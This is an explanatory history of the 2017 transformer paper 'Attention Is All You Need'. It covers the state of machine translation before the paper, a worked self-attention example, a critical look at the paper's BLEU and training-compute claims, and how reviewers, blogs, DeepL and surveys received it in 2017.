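# How the 2017 Transformer Paper Was Received Inside and Outside Google

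## The paper and the state of machine translation in 2017

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models, including the ones that run ChatGPT and its competitors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better and faster way to translate. They posted the paper on 12 June 2017 to arXiv, a public server for research manuscripts, and presented it that December at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS).

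Eight people wrote "Attention Is All You Need." Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit and Llion Jones worked at Google Research. Aidan Gomez of the University of Toronto contributed while at Google Brain, and Illia Polosukhin while at Google Research. All eight later left Google. In a footnote, they say that they contributed equally, that their names are in random order, and that Uszkoreit made the original proposal.

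"Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer, the design that modern AI runs on, as a translation result. To judge who recognized its importance, and when, a reader needs some idea of what research was already available in June 2017.

*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017), a tutorial from March 2017, presented translation as the representative case of a much larger class of problems, those that map one sequence to another. Neubig pointed out that, on a loose enough reading, this class includes every computer program. Someone who saw the transformer as a translation model could therefore still expect it to help with summarising text or recognising speech, though this was far from expecting ChatGPT.

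### Encoder, decoder, attention

A neural translation system in early 2017 had two halves. An encoder read the source sentence and turned it into numbers, and a decoder turned those numbers into a sentence in the other language, one word at a time. Both halves were usually recurrent networks (RNNs). An RNN keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every word:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

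Here x_t is the current word and h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word. The standard recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds learned gates that control what the network keeps and drops, so information from early words survives longer.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a plain neural translation system at Google. One four-layer LSTM read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. A second LSTM wrote the French from those numbers alone. Five such models together scored 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase.

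BLEU is the usual automatic measure of machine translation quality. It gives a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short runs of words the machine translation shares with human reference translations. BLEU is easy to compute and roughly matches human judgement over a whole test set, but it does not directly measure grammar or meaning.

The 2014 system had trouble connecting words that were far apart, as shown by how much it improved when the source sentence was fed in backwards. Reversal raised its score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation, but they thought it helped because it put the first English words right next to the first French ones.

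It also had to squeeze a six-word sentence and a sixty-word sentence into the same 8,000 numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this kind of fixed-size summary was a bottleneck, and added attention to get around it. Their encoder kept one vector h_j for every source word. For each target word i, the decoder then computed a fresh weighted average of them:

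c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

A small network scored how well source word j matched the word the decoder was about to produce. The softmax function turned the scores into the weights α_ij, which are positive and add up to one. The model scored 26.75 BLEU with attention and 17.82 without it. These were single models with small vocabularies, so their scores can't be fairly compared with the 34.8 above. Attention also kept quality steady on sentences of 50 words or more, where the plain version's quality dropped sharply.

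After that, attention became a normal part of a translation system. It remained an attachment, though. RNNs still did the reading and the writing.

### What reading in order costs

An RNN computes each state from the previous one, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), so it cannot compute its state at word 20 until it has finished word 19. Graphics processors (GPUs), and the TPU chips that Google designed for neural networks, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but an RNN can use them for only a small amount of work at each step. Engineers can use more of the chip's capacity by processing many sentences in parallel, but memory limits how many.

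Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, ran a straightforward LSTM on an Nvidia GPU and got about 0.4 trillion operations per second out of a possible 5.8, less than a tenth. They then made the same computation 11 times faster, mostly by merging small operations into bigger ones and overlapping the layers, which brought the chip to roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its peak. RNNs could therefore use GPUs well, but it took effort and the right network shape, and by default they used them badly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) still lists batch size, layer width and sequence length as things that affect how busy an RNN keeps a GPU.

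Google's own numbers look worse but are harder to interpret. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, measured six production networks on a TPU with a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. Two LSTMs, one of them part of Google's translation system, reached 3.7 and 2.8 trillion, while one convolutional network reached 86 trillion. But these networks were serving users, not training, and the LSTMs spent most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Two simple networks without recurrence hit the same memory limit, at 12.3 and 9.7 trillion, so processing words in order explains at most part of the LSTMs' low speed.

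The clearest evidence that recurrence was a handicap is the design of Google's best system, GNMT. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described GNMT, which Google put into Google Translate that year. GNMT had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them. Wu and colleagues gave each layer its own GPU, so that the second layer could start on word one while the first moved on to word two.

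That arrangement constrained the network's design. Reading a sentence in both directions helps because the clue to a word may come after it. GNMT did this only in the bottom encoder layer, since a layer above a bidirectional one can't start until both passes finish. The attention mechanism used the output of the decoder's bottom layer for the same reason. Wu and colleagues wrote that using the top layer would have eliminated all parallelism in the decoder. Even with these compromises, training on 36 million English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs. Kaiser co-wrote both this paper and the transformer paper, so at least one of the eight transformer authors knew the problem firsthand.

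Researchers usually measure the computation used in training in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Vaswani and colleagues estimated it by multiplying training time, number of GPUs and the sustained speed of each GPU. For GNMT, they multiplied six days by 96 GPUs by 2.8 trillion operations per second, which gives about 1.4 × 10^20. This method counts the time a GPU sits idle between words as if it were computing, so the estimate reflects chip time more than arithmetic.

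GNMT was still an improvement. Judging by human raters' scores, it made about 60% fewer errors than Google's old phrase-based system on fairly simple, isolated sentences. The same paper also gives reason to be cautious about BLEU. An extra round of training aimed directly at the BLEU score raised it from 40.35 to 41.16, while the raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that 500 sentences may have been too few to show a difference. Still, readers may not notice a gain of less than one BLEU point.

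### The competitors that had already dropped recurrence

By June 2017 two laboratories had built translation models without an RNN. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) presented ByteNet, a convolutional network from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. ByteNet computes each position from a small window of neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere, so during training it can compute all positions at once. Stacking layers widens the range of input that each position can draw on. ByteNet also spaces out the inputs to each window, doubling the gap from layer to layer, so this range grows exponentially with depth.

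Kalchbrenner and colleagues wanted a translation network's running time to grow only in proportion to sentence length, preferably with the work done in parallel. They also wanted its representation of the source to grow with the source, and signals to have only a short path to travel between any two words. They compared existing designs on these points in a table. Vaswani and colleagues later argued for self-attention with a very similar table, which compared the amount of computation, the number of sequential steps and the path length, and they thanked Kalchbrenner in their acknowledgements. On English to German, Kalchbrenner and colleagues' own network, ByteNet, scored 23.75 BLEU working letter by letter, ahead of a letter-by-letter GNMT (22.62) and behind the best GNMT (24.61).

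Facebook published *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) in May, about a month before the transformer paper. Its model, ConvS2S, beat GNMT's best single models, scoring 25.16 BLEU against 24.61 on English to German and 40.51 against 39.92 on English to French. It also translated 9.3 times as fast, even on a weaker GPU.

In hindsight, ConvS2S seems to have had many of the transformer's parts. It marked each word with its position, since convolutions don't keep track of where a word falls in a sentence. Every decoder layer had attention, computed with plain dot products, and going from one such layer to five slowed training by only 4%. But the French decoder could cover only 25 words, and linking more distant words took more layers. Training was also slow, taking 37 days on eight GPUs for French, although that was still about half of GNMT's total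 GPU time.

The speed problem was well known in 2017, and two respectable solutions were already in print, the newer one only a month old when the transformer paper appeared. A busy researcher could reasonably see the transformer as one more attempt at the same problem. It was also possible to speed up training without dropping recurrence. That September, *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (Martin and Cundy, 2017) kept recurrence but made the step from one state to the next linear, which allows parallel training along the sequence. The method sped up several recurrent designs by as much as nine times.

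### Self-attention by hand

Bahdanau's attention connected the words of the translation to the words of the source, while self-attention connects the words of one sentence to each other. Self-attention existed before 2017, nearly always alongside an RNN, though Uszkoreit had co-written a paper that used it without one. The new step in "Attention Is All You Need" was to build a whole translation system out of self-attention.

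In *Transformer*, an August post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) explained the appeal of self-attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". An RNN has to process every word between "bank" and "river" in turn before it can determine which kind of bank this is, whereas self-attention compares the two words directly.

The layer starts with one vector per word and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query stands for what the word is looking for, the key for what other words can match it on, and the value for what it passes along. Stack the queries of all the words into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, and the operation is

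Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of each key. Take the three-word sentence "river bank floods", with keys of length four, and follow the word "bank". Suppose its query is (2, 1, 0, 0). All the numbers here are invented.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
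| floods | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (8, 0) |

Softmax computes the weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives 7.39/11.11, 2.72/11.11 and 1/11.11. The output for "bank" is the weighted average of the values, about (8.6, 1.2). In this example, the first entry means "to do with water" and the second "to do with money", though entries in a real network have no such labels. "Bank" started at (5, 5), evenly split between the two meanings, and its output now represents a river bank.

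"River" and "floods" go through the same procedure with their own queries. The nine dot products form a three-by-three table, QKᵀ, and a GPU computes the whole table in one matrix multiplication, so it processes all the words in parallel. But the table grows with the square of the text's length, so 30 words need 900 scores and 3,000 words need nine million. This hardly mattered for single sentences in 2017.

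Dividing by √d_k offsets the larger dot products that longer keys produce. Without the division, "river" would take 0.87 of the weight in the example. With longer keys, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word, and the gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, would shrink towards zero.

The transformer repeats this operation many times. Its encoder has six layers, each with a self-attention step followed by a small ordinary neural network that processes every position separately. The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention step that uses the encoder's output, much as Bahdanau's did. Each attention step runs eight smaller copies in parallel, called heads, which can track different relations between words. Every step adds its result to its input and rescales the sum, which keeps deep stacks trainable. Self-attention alone does not account for word order,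 so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. A mask in the decoder prevents each position from using later words, so training can process every position of a known translation at once. In use, the decoder still produces one word at a time, like its predecessors.

The translation models learned only from sentence pairs, about 4.5 million for German and 36 million for French. They had no pretraining, in which a model is trained on large amounts of unlabelled text before being adapted or prompted for particular tasks. Bahdanau and colleagues had noted in 2014 that an encoder could be pretrained on a much larger body of text in a single language, but they did not do this themselves.

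## What the paper itself claimed and showed

Vaswani and colleagues claimed in "Attention Is All You Need" that the transformer translated better than existing systems and took much less computation to train. They supported this with a theoretical comparison of layer types, a table of translation scores and training computation, and experiments on variants of the model. A longer version added a test on grammatical parsing. The claims hold up well overall, but the one about computation is much stronger in some comparisons than in others.

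### The argument from layer types

The theoretical comparison covers the amount of computation in one layer, the number of steps that must run in order, and the longest path a signal travels between two words. Here n is the number of words in the sentence, d is the length of the vector that represents each word, and k is the width of a convolution's window. The numbers below are for a 30-word sentence, with d = 512, as in the smaller transformer, and k = 3.

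| Layer | Operations, by formula | For 30 words | Steps in order | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²·d | 0.46 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n·d² | 7.9 million | 30 | 30 |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | 24 million | 1 | about 3 |
| Self-attention over 10 neighbours | 10·n·d | 0.15 million | 1 | 3 |

These formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors, so the numbers are only rough. The convolutional path length of about 3 also assumes widely spaced windows like ByteNet's, and with ordinary windows it would be about 10.

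The column on sequential steps is the best supported because it follows from the definitions, and anyone could check it by hand in 2017. The advantage applies to training, not to writing out a translation.

The column of operation counts is easier to misread. Self-attention takes fewer operations than recurrence only when n is smaller than d, which is true of nearly all single sentences. At 3,000 words, it would need about six times as many operations as the recurrent layer. The formula also covers only the comparisons between words. A full encoder layer has four learned matrices around the attention step and a feed-forward network, which together take about 12·n·d² multiplications, compared with about 8·n·d² for an LSTM layer of the same width. At sentence length, a transformer layer therefore does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer, but it is faster because it does that arithmetic in parallel.

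Path length is the only one of the three that bears on quality. Vaswani and colleagues relied on earlier research for the premise that networks learn links between distant words more easily when the path is short. They did not test this premise by scoring long sentences separately. They also noted that taking a weighted average over many words blurs detail, and they used several attention heads to counteract this. With one head instead of eight and the same amount of computation, the model scored 0.9 BLEU lower.

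Their other evidence is a handful of pictures. In one, several heads connect "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence. Uszkoreit gave a similar example in Google's August blog post, using two sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. French needs a different pronoun for each. The transformer got both right, but the version of Google Translate then in service did not. These examples show that the network can use the direct path, but not how often that improves a translation.

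### Scores and training costs

The main experiment used two standard test sets from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), English to German and English to French. Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million parameters (the numbers a network learns) and took 12 hours to train. The big model had 213 million and took three and a half days.

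The rival scores came from published papers. Deep-Att is another recurrent system. Shazeer had led the work on MoE (mixture of experts), a version of GNMT that passes each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | German BLEU | German FLOPs | French BLEU | French FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | not given | not given | not given |
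| Deep-Att | not given | not given | 39.2 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Deep-Att ensemble | not given | not given | 40.4 | 8.0 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
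| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Dividing each rival's training cost by the transformer's gives the ratios below. A number above 1 means that the transformer was cheaper.

| Rival | Against base, German | Against big, German | Against big, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S | 2.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
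| MoE | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GNMT ensemble | 55 | 7.8 | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 23 | 3.3 | 52 |

The base model's German result is the best evidence in the paper. It beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, and took about a third as much compute to train as ConvS2S, the rival that needed the least. A week after the paper, *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* (Kaiser, 2017) announced the release of the team's code and reported that a small transformer reached 24.9 BLEU on German after one day on a single GPU. GNMT had needed a day on 96 GPUs to reach 24.6. The GPUs were probably not the same model, but that is unlikely to explain a 96-to-1 gap.

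The big model, which achieved the headline German score of 28.4, took as much compute to train as GNMT, slightly more than MoE and 2.4 times as much as ConvS2S. It took less compute only than the ensembles, and Vaswani and colleagues appear to have estimated each ensemble's compute at eight times that of its single model, which builds a factor of eight into those ratios. They wrote in their caption that the Transformer achieves better scores "at a fraction of the training cost" on both language pairs, but this is wrong for the big model on German when it is compared with single models.

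The Transformer's score of 28.4 is still impressive, at 2.4 points above MoE for about the same training compute. The table offers slight evidence that ConvS2S couldn't have matched it with 2.4 times as much compute, since eight copies of ConvS2S together gained only 1.2 points over one. But training eight copies is a wasteful way to use compute, and one larger ConvS2S might have done better.

The pattern reverses on French, where the claim about training compute holds easily and the claim about quality is weaker. The big model beat the best previous single system by 0.4 BLEU with about a fifth of the compute, but its score of 41.0 was slightly below both the GNMT and the ConvS2S ensembles. The base model scored 38.1, below every other French system in the table. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in their introduction that twelve hours of training could reach a new state of the art, but that was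 true only of German.

In August, Uszkoreit described the saving as "up to an order of magnitude". The largest saving over a single system that the Transformer also outscored was a factor of 7, so he rounded up a little.

All these figures are estimated from chip time, as described above for GNMT, using an assumed speed for each type of GPU. These speeds are 9.5 trillion operations per second for the P100 and 2.8 trillion for GNMT's older K80. The big model took 28 GPU-days for German and GNMT took 96, but adjusting for speed rightly reduces the transformer's advantage because its chips were much faster.

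A more serious gap is that nobody trained a recurrent network in the same way for comparison. The transformer differed from its rivals in more than attention. Vaswani and colleagues also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. In their experiments, removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 BLEU and removing label smoothing lowered it by 0.5. The base model's lead over the best earlier English-to-German ensemble was 0.9. Some of the rivals used such techniques too, so one can't simply subtract these numbers from the lead, but a sceptical reader in 2017 could fairly ask how much of it came from the training methods.

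### What happened when the model got bigger

The paper comes closest to showing a scaling trend in its experiments on variants of the model. Vaswani and colleagues changed one part of the base model at a time and scored the result on German sentences from the 2013 test set, which they used for development. They also reported perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely options, so lower is better.

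| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors of 256 instead of 512 | 28 | 5.75 | 24.5 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 36 | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 layers | 50 | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| Half-width feed-forward network | 53 | 5.12 | 25.4 |
| Base | 65 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 8 layers | 80 | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Double-width feed-forward network | 90 | 4.75 | 26.2 |
| Vectors of 1,024 | 168 | 4.66 | 26.0 |
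| Big | 213 | 4.33 | 26.4 |

Perplexity improves with every increase in model size, except for the two-layer model. BLEU improves less steadily and levels off, with only 0.6 points between the base and big models. Someone who looked only at BLEU, as most translation researchers would, could have concluded that larger models would bring little further improvement, but the perplexity results give less reason to think so.

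However, the big model trained for three times as many steps as the others and with more dropout, so its last improvement can't be attributed to size alone. The paper reports only one score for each variant, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 BLEU could be chance.

Going from the base to the big model added 1.1 BLEU on German and 2.9 on French, where the data set was eight times as large. The larger gain on French could mean that bigger transformers can make use of more data. It could also mean that the base model stopped training too early on French, since it ran for the same number of steps on both languages and so went through the French data an eighth as many times. The paper has no experiment that could separate the two explanations.

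Vaswani and colleagues said little about the effect of model size, noting that "as expected, bigger models are better". They didn't plot quality against size or predict how a model with a billion parameters would perform. They were more interested in a smaller result, that shortening the keys hurt quality, and suggested that a more sophisticated function than the dot product might work better for comparing words.

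### The one test beyond translation

Constituency parsing breaks a sentence into a tree of grammatical phrases, which can contain smaller phrases. A translation model can attempt it if the tree is written out as a string of symbols, but the task is hard because the string is much longer than the sentence and has to obey strict rules. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser found.

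Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to parse sentences, using about 40,000 hand-parsed examples from the *Wall Street Journal*. It scored 91.3. With the same training data, an earlier recurrent model of the same general kind, which Kaiser had worked on, had scored 88.3, and the best specialised parser had scored 91.7. With about 17 million more sentences labelled by existing parsers, the transformer scored 92.7.

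"Attention Is All You Need" reported that only one earlier system had done better, a grammar-based recurrent network that scored 93.3 in its strongest form. This was a minor error, because the paper's own table includes a second, a 2015 multi-task model that Kaiser also co-authored, which scored 93.0. Uszkoreit repeated the "all but one" claim in August.

The small amount of work behind the result is more impressive. The team adjusted only a few settings and kept the rest from translation. Kaiser wrote that setting up the task took a few days and that good results came "in only a week", to the team's "pleasant surprise". This was the best evidence available that the transformer was useful beyond translation, because a barely modified translation model, trained on a small data set, nearly matched specialised parsing methods developed over decades. But parsing, like translation, was still a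 task of turning a sentence into a string, learned from labelled examples.

### Which version the reviewers read

The paper exists in several versions that report different results. The abstract on the NIPS website describes a single model with 165 million parameters that scores 27.5 on German and 41.1 on French. The PDF on the same site, which is the conference proceedings text, gives 28.4 and 41.0 and has no parsing section. The longer arXiv text includes that section. In its final version, the abstract and results table give 41.8 for French, which would beat both ensembles, but the running text still gives 41.0. Vaswani and colleagues posted the seventh arXiv version on 2 August 2023, six years after the first.

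The website's abstract is most likely left over from the original submission. If so, the German score rose by 0.9 BLEU within weeks. Kaiser listed the higher score, 28.4, in the 19 June post about the code. A new code library may explain much of the gain. In a footnote to the proceedings text, Vaswani and colleagues credited Kaiser and Gomez with replacing the old library, "greatly improving results". Given how much the score rose after submission, the design could probably have been improved further.

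The reviewers probably judged the older, weaker text. In the published reviews of "Attention Is All You Need", the second reviewer put the improvement at "about 1 BLEU point", which matches the old abstract's "over 1 BLEU" and not the later "over 2". The same reviewer asked for a mathematical definition of multi-head attention, which the published text includes. But the first reviewer mentioned parsing and had looked through the code, so they had seen more than the proceedings paper contains. The extra material probably came from the public arXiv text and code, though NIPS also let authors attach supplementary material. NIPS limited submissions to eight pages, excluding references, which may be why the conference version left out parsing.

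### The plans, and what was missing

The paper's conclusion briefly discusses future work. Vaswani and colleagues were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to apply them to other tasks, extending the transformer to "images, audio and video". Since full self-attention requires a lot of computation on such long inputs, they planned to study versions in which each position attends only to nearby positions. They also hoped to make generating output less sequential.

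The team expected the transformer to be useful outside translation, and outside text. By the end of August, Uszkoreit was presenting it as a design for "language understanding" in general, and reported that work on images and video had started. The plan was ambitious, but it involved applying the architecture to more tasks, each with its own training data. It did not include training one model to pick up many abilities from reading large amounts of text.

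A language modelling experiment, in which a network learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, would have come closest to that, but the paper doesn't include one. Its perplexities come from a decoder that has access to the sentence it is translating, so they are weak evidence of how well a transformer would predict text without a source sentence. The team could have run such an experiment. Shazeer had co-written a 2016 paper on the limits of language modelling, which Vaswani and colleagues cite, and the code that Kaiser released a week later included a standard language modelling data set.

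"Attention Is All You Need" includes no pretraining and no model larger than 213 million parameters. Vaswani and colleagues did not use human raters to compare translations, although the GNMT team had. They also did not predict what much larger transformers might do or suggest that the design could lead to general ability.

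## What reviewers and other readers wrote in 2017

What readers wrote about the transformer paper in 2017 is better evidence of how it looked at the time than what they said afterwards, because none of them knew about ChatGPT in 2017. The record is fairly small and consists of three conference reviews, some blog posts and forum comments, a competitor's press release, and a handful of surveys and year-end lists.

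### The three conference reviews

NIPS published three anonymous reviews of Vaswani and colleagues' paper. The first reviewer, the most enthusiastic of the three, had reimplemented the model and looked through the team's code before calling the paper "a clear accept". They reported that it was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to reproduce the results. They also made the only real prediction in the three reviews, that the work would have a significant impact on natural language processing (NLP) "almost instantly".

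The reviewer's reason was that NLP relied heavily on sequence-to-sequence models, so a better one could replace the older ones in many systems. The reviewer therefore expected the transformer to matter beyond translation, but mainly as a better component for things people were already building.

The same reviewer thought that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly novel, and that the achievement was to combine them and get the details right, so that the result worked as well as an LSTM. The model had just outscored every LSTM on English-to-German translation, so this was a modest assessment, and it may reflect how much trouble the reviewer had with the model. Many of the settings appeared only in the code. The schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, also seemed to matter a lot. Simple stochastic gradient descent, the most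 basic standard training method, worked fine for LSTMs but seemed to fail for the transformer. A researcher who put a transformer into an existing LSTM setup could therefore have got poor results and blamed the design.

The second reviewer was more measured. They saw two main advantages, faster training and a gain of about 1 BLEU point, and called the architecture "entirely novel". This probably doesn't contradict the first reviewer, since the team combined familiar parts in a new way.

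This reviewer also asked for significance tests on the variants of the model, to check that the differences between them were larger than chance would explain, and for separate scores on long sentences, to test the argument about path length. Those scores would also have helped readers judge whether the design could handle longer texts. Both were good requests, but the published paper includes neither the tests nor the scores.

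The third review is one short paragraph and is favourable throughout. The reviewer found the paper easy to follow, praised its "useful hints", and hoped to see a more in-depth version. They also thought it gave enough detail for others to replicate the work, but the first reviewer, who had tried to replicate it, had to look in the code for settings.

None of the three reviewers asked what would happen with a much larger model or much more data, or discussed the team's plans for images, audio and video. This is only weak evidence that they saw no wider potential in the transformer, because a reviewer's job is to decide whether a paper's claims hold up and whether the conference should accept it.

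Niki Parmar, a co-author, recalled almost seven years later that one review was positive, one was extremely positive, and one amounted to "This is OK". The extremely positive one must be the first. The lukewarm one is harder to identify, since the second reviewer mostly asked for clarifications and the third had no complaints. Parmar may have been thinking of the reviewers' scores, which do not appear with the published text, or of earlier drafts.

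### The poster session

Vaswani and colleagues presented the paper at NIPS as a poster, standing beside a printed summary and explaining it to whoever stopped. The organisers also chose a minority of accepted papers for talks, but this was not one of them. They evidently did not see it as one of the year's highlights, though they were comparing it with work from all of machine learning, and the reviewers had probably read the submitted version, which had a lower German score.

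The authors remember the session, held on the evening of 6 December, as packed. It lasted four hours, and they talked until they were hoarse. Jakob Uszkoreit recalls that there was still a crowd at 10:30 pm, when security told them to leave. He may have been most pleased when Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, came over to praise the work.

These are old memories from people with good reason to remember the evening fondly, but they fit what the first reviewer had written months earlier about the interest in the paper. They don't show what interested the crowd, which could have been the translation scores, the training speed or something more ambitious.

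### Google's blog post and the first public reactions

Google introduced the transformer to a wider audience on 31 August 2017, in the research blog post by Uszkoreit. He left translation out of the title, calling the transformer "A Novel Neural Network Architecture for Language Understanding". This description was broader than the paper's, but the evidence was still the translation results and one result on parsing.

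Uszkoreit's post also presented that evidence in a slightly flattering way, because its charts compared only single models. This put the transformer first in the French chart, although two ensembles in the conference paper's table had scored a little higher. More usefully, he told readers that they could download the team's code and train their own transformers with a few commands, so anyone with the hardware could check the results.

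On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a link to the post received 280 points and 19 comments. One commenter imagined that the transformer could lead to useful chatbots, and another doubted it. Others stressed that attention was not new.

The commenter who imagined chatbots turned out to be right, but this was a passing thought in a short thread. Recent experience supported the doubter. In January 2018, the researcher Sebastian Ruder reported in his newsletter, NLP News (*2017 Year in Review, 2018 Prognoses, Semi-supervised learning, CTC networks*, 2018), that Facebook was shutting down its assistant M. He saw this as part of a larger trend of companies phasing out text chatbots while voice assistants prevailed.

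The commenters who said that attention was not new were also right, and the authors would have agreed. In October 2017 Illia Polosukhin, one of the authors, who had left Google and was working on his start-up NEAR.ai, presented the paper at the AI Ukraine conference. On one slide he listed four papers from 2016 that had already used some form of self-attention. He introduced the transformer as a way to avoid the problems of recurrent networks, then described the design, the results and the parsing experiment.

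Polosukhin did not mention chatbots, images or much larger models on his slides. He no longer worked for Google, so he was probably freer than his co-authors to speculate, and he may have done so aloud during the talk.

Someone posted a more detailed reaction to Vaswani and colleagues' paper in reading notes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The notes are undated, but they refer to several papers from the spring of 2017 as recent, so the writer probably made them that summer. The writer called it "a very good paper" and its result "awesome", and saw it as the latest attempt to improve sequence-to-sequence models, after ByteNet and ConvS2S. The writer also thought the experiments were "quite weak", because they couldn't tell where the improvement over ConvS2S came from. They guessed that it came from self-attention, which ConvS2S lacked.

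The same reader was puzzled by the purpose of self-attention. Translation models at the time often repeated phrases or left out parts of the source, and another recent paper had used a kind of self-attention to stop the repetition. The reader mistakenly assumed that the transformer's self-attention had the same purpose and couldn't see how it would work. The mistake was understandable, because the reader already had that use in mind.

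Readers in 2017 had particular reason to ask where the improvement came from. WildML's *AI and Deep Learning in 2017* (2017), a review of the year by Denny Britz, described growing worries about whether results in the field were reliable. Researchers had found that simple LSTMs, when carefully tuned, could outperform newer language models. Ali Rahimi compared recent deep learning to alchemy in a talk at the NIPS conference where the transformer had its poster.

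### DeepL's comparison

The German company DeepL launched its translation service in late August 2017, just before Google's blog post. A footnote in the launch announcement, carried in insideHPC's *German Tech Company DeepL Launches DeepL Translator* (2017), gives the previous English-to-German record as 28.4 BLEU, "achieved by the Google research department". That is the big transformer's score, though DeepL did not name the model. DeepL reported a score of 31.1 for its own system on the same test set.

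It reported 44.7 on English to French, more than three points above the previous record. It did not name the record holder, and the margin is consistent with either the transformer or the ConvS2S ensemble.

Within three months of the paper's release, a competitor was treating the transformer's German result as the one to beat, which is good evidence that people who built translation systems were paying attention.

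The scores are much less useful for comparing the two designs. DeepL had gathered over a billion translated texts through Linguee, its online dictionary, while the transformer had learned German from about 4.5 million sentence pairs. DeepL also had a supercomputer in Iceland that was dozens of times more powerful than the transformer team's eight-GPU machine. And Linguee collected its translations by crawling the web, where the test sentences had been public for years, so DeepL's training data could have included some of them.

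DeepL's network may even have been related to the transformer. The company advertised a "revolutionary neural architecture", but its chief technology officer, Jaroslaw Kutylowski, revealed little about it in an interview with the translation trade publication Slator. He said the team read a lot of published research and combined it with their own ideas. He also thought BLEU was reaching its limits. BLEU compares a translation with one human version when there may be many good ones, so a system could end up imitating one translator's choices. This criticism would apply equally to the transformer's record and DeepL's.

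Outside experts were wary of DeepL's announcement. John Tinsley, who ran a machine translation company, told Slator that there was too little information for anyone to substantiate the claims. The consultant Kirti Vashee thought the system was slightly better than its rivals but "far from revolutionary".

DeepL also reported that translators in blind tests had preferred its output by three to one over the services that Google, Microsoft and Facebook were then running. Google Translate had not yet switched to the transformer. The German research centre DFKI later compared DeepL with Google Translate on German and English using *TQ-AutoTest*, a semi-automatic testing tool, and confirmed that DeepL was better. Both comparisons were with Google's product rather than its best research model.

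Slator did not mention the transformer in its report on DeepL's launch or in the interview with Kutylowski. A professional translation buyer could have followed the DeepL story closely that autumn and seen the transformer only as an unnamed system in a footnote.

### Surveys and year-end lists

Even people who followed AI research closely could miss the transformer. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field in August, eight weeks after the transformer paper came out, and did not mention the transformer in its section on attention. It also described convolutional networks as structurally ill-suited to translation, three months after Facebook had published ConvS2S, a convolutional translation model. A survey takes months to write, and this one was probably out of date on translation, so the omission is hardly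 evidence that Young and colleagues thought the transformer unimportant.

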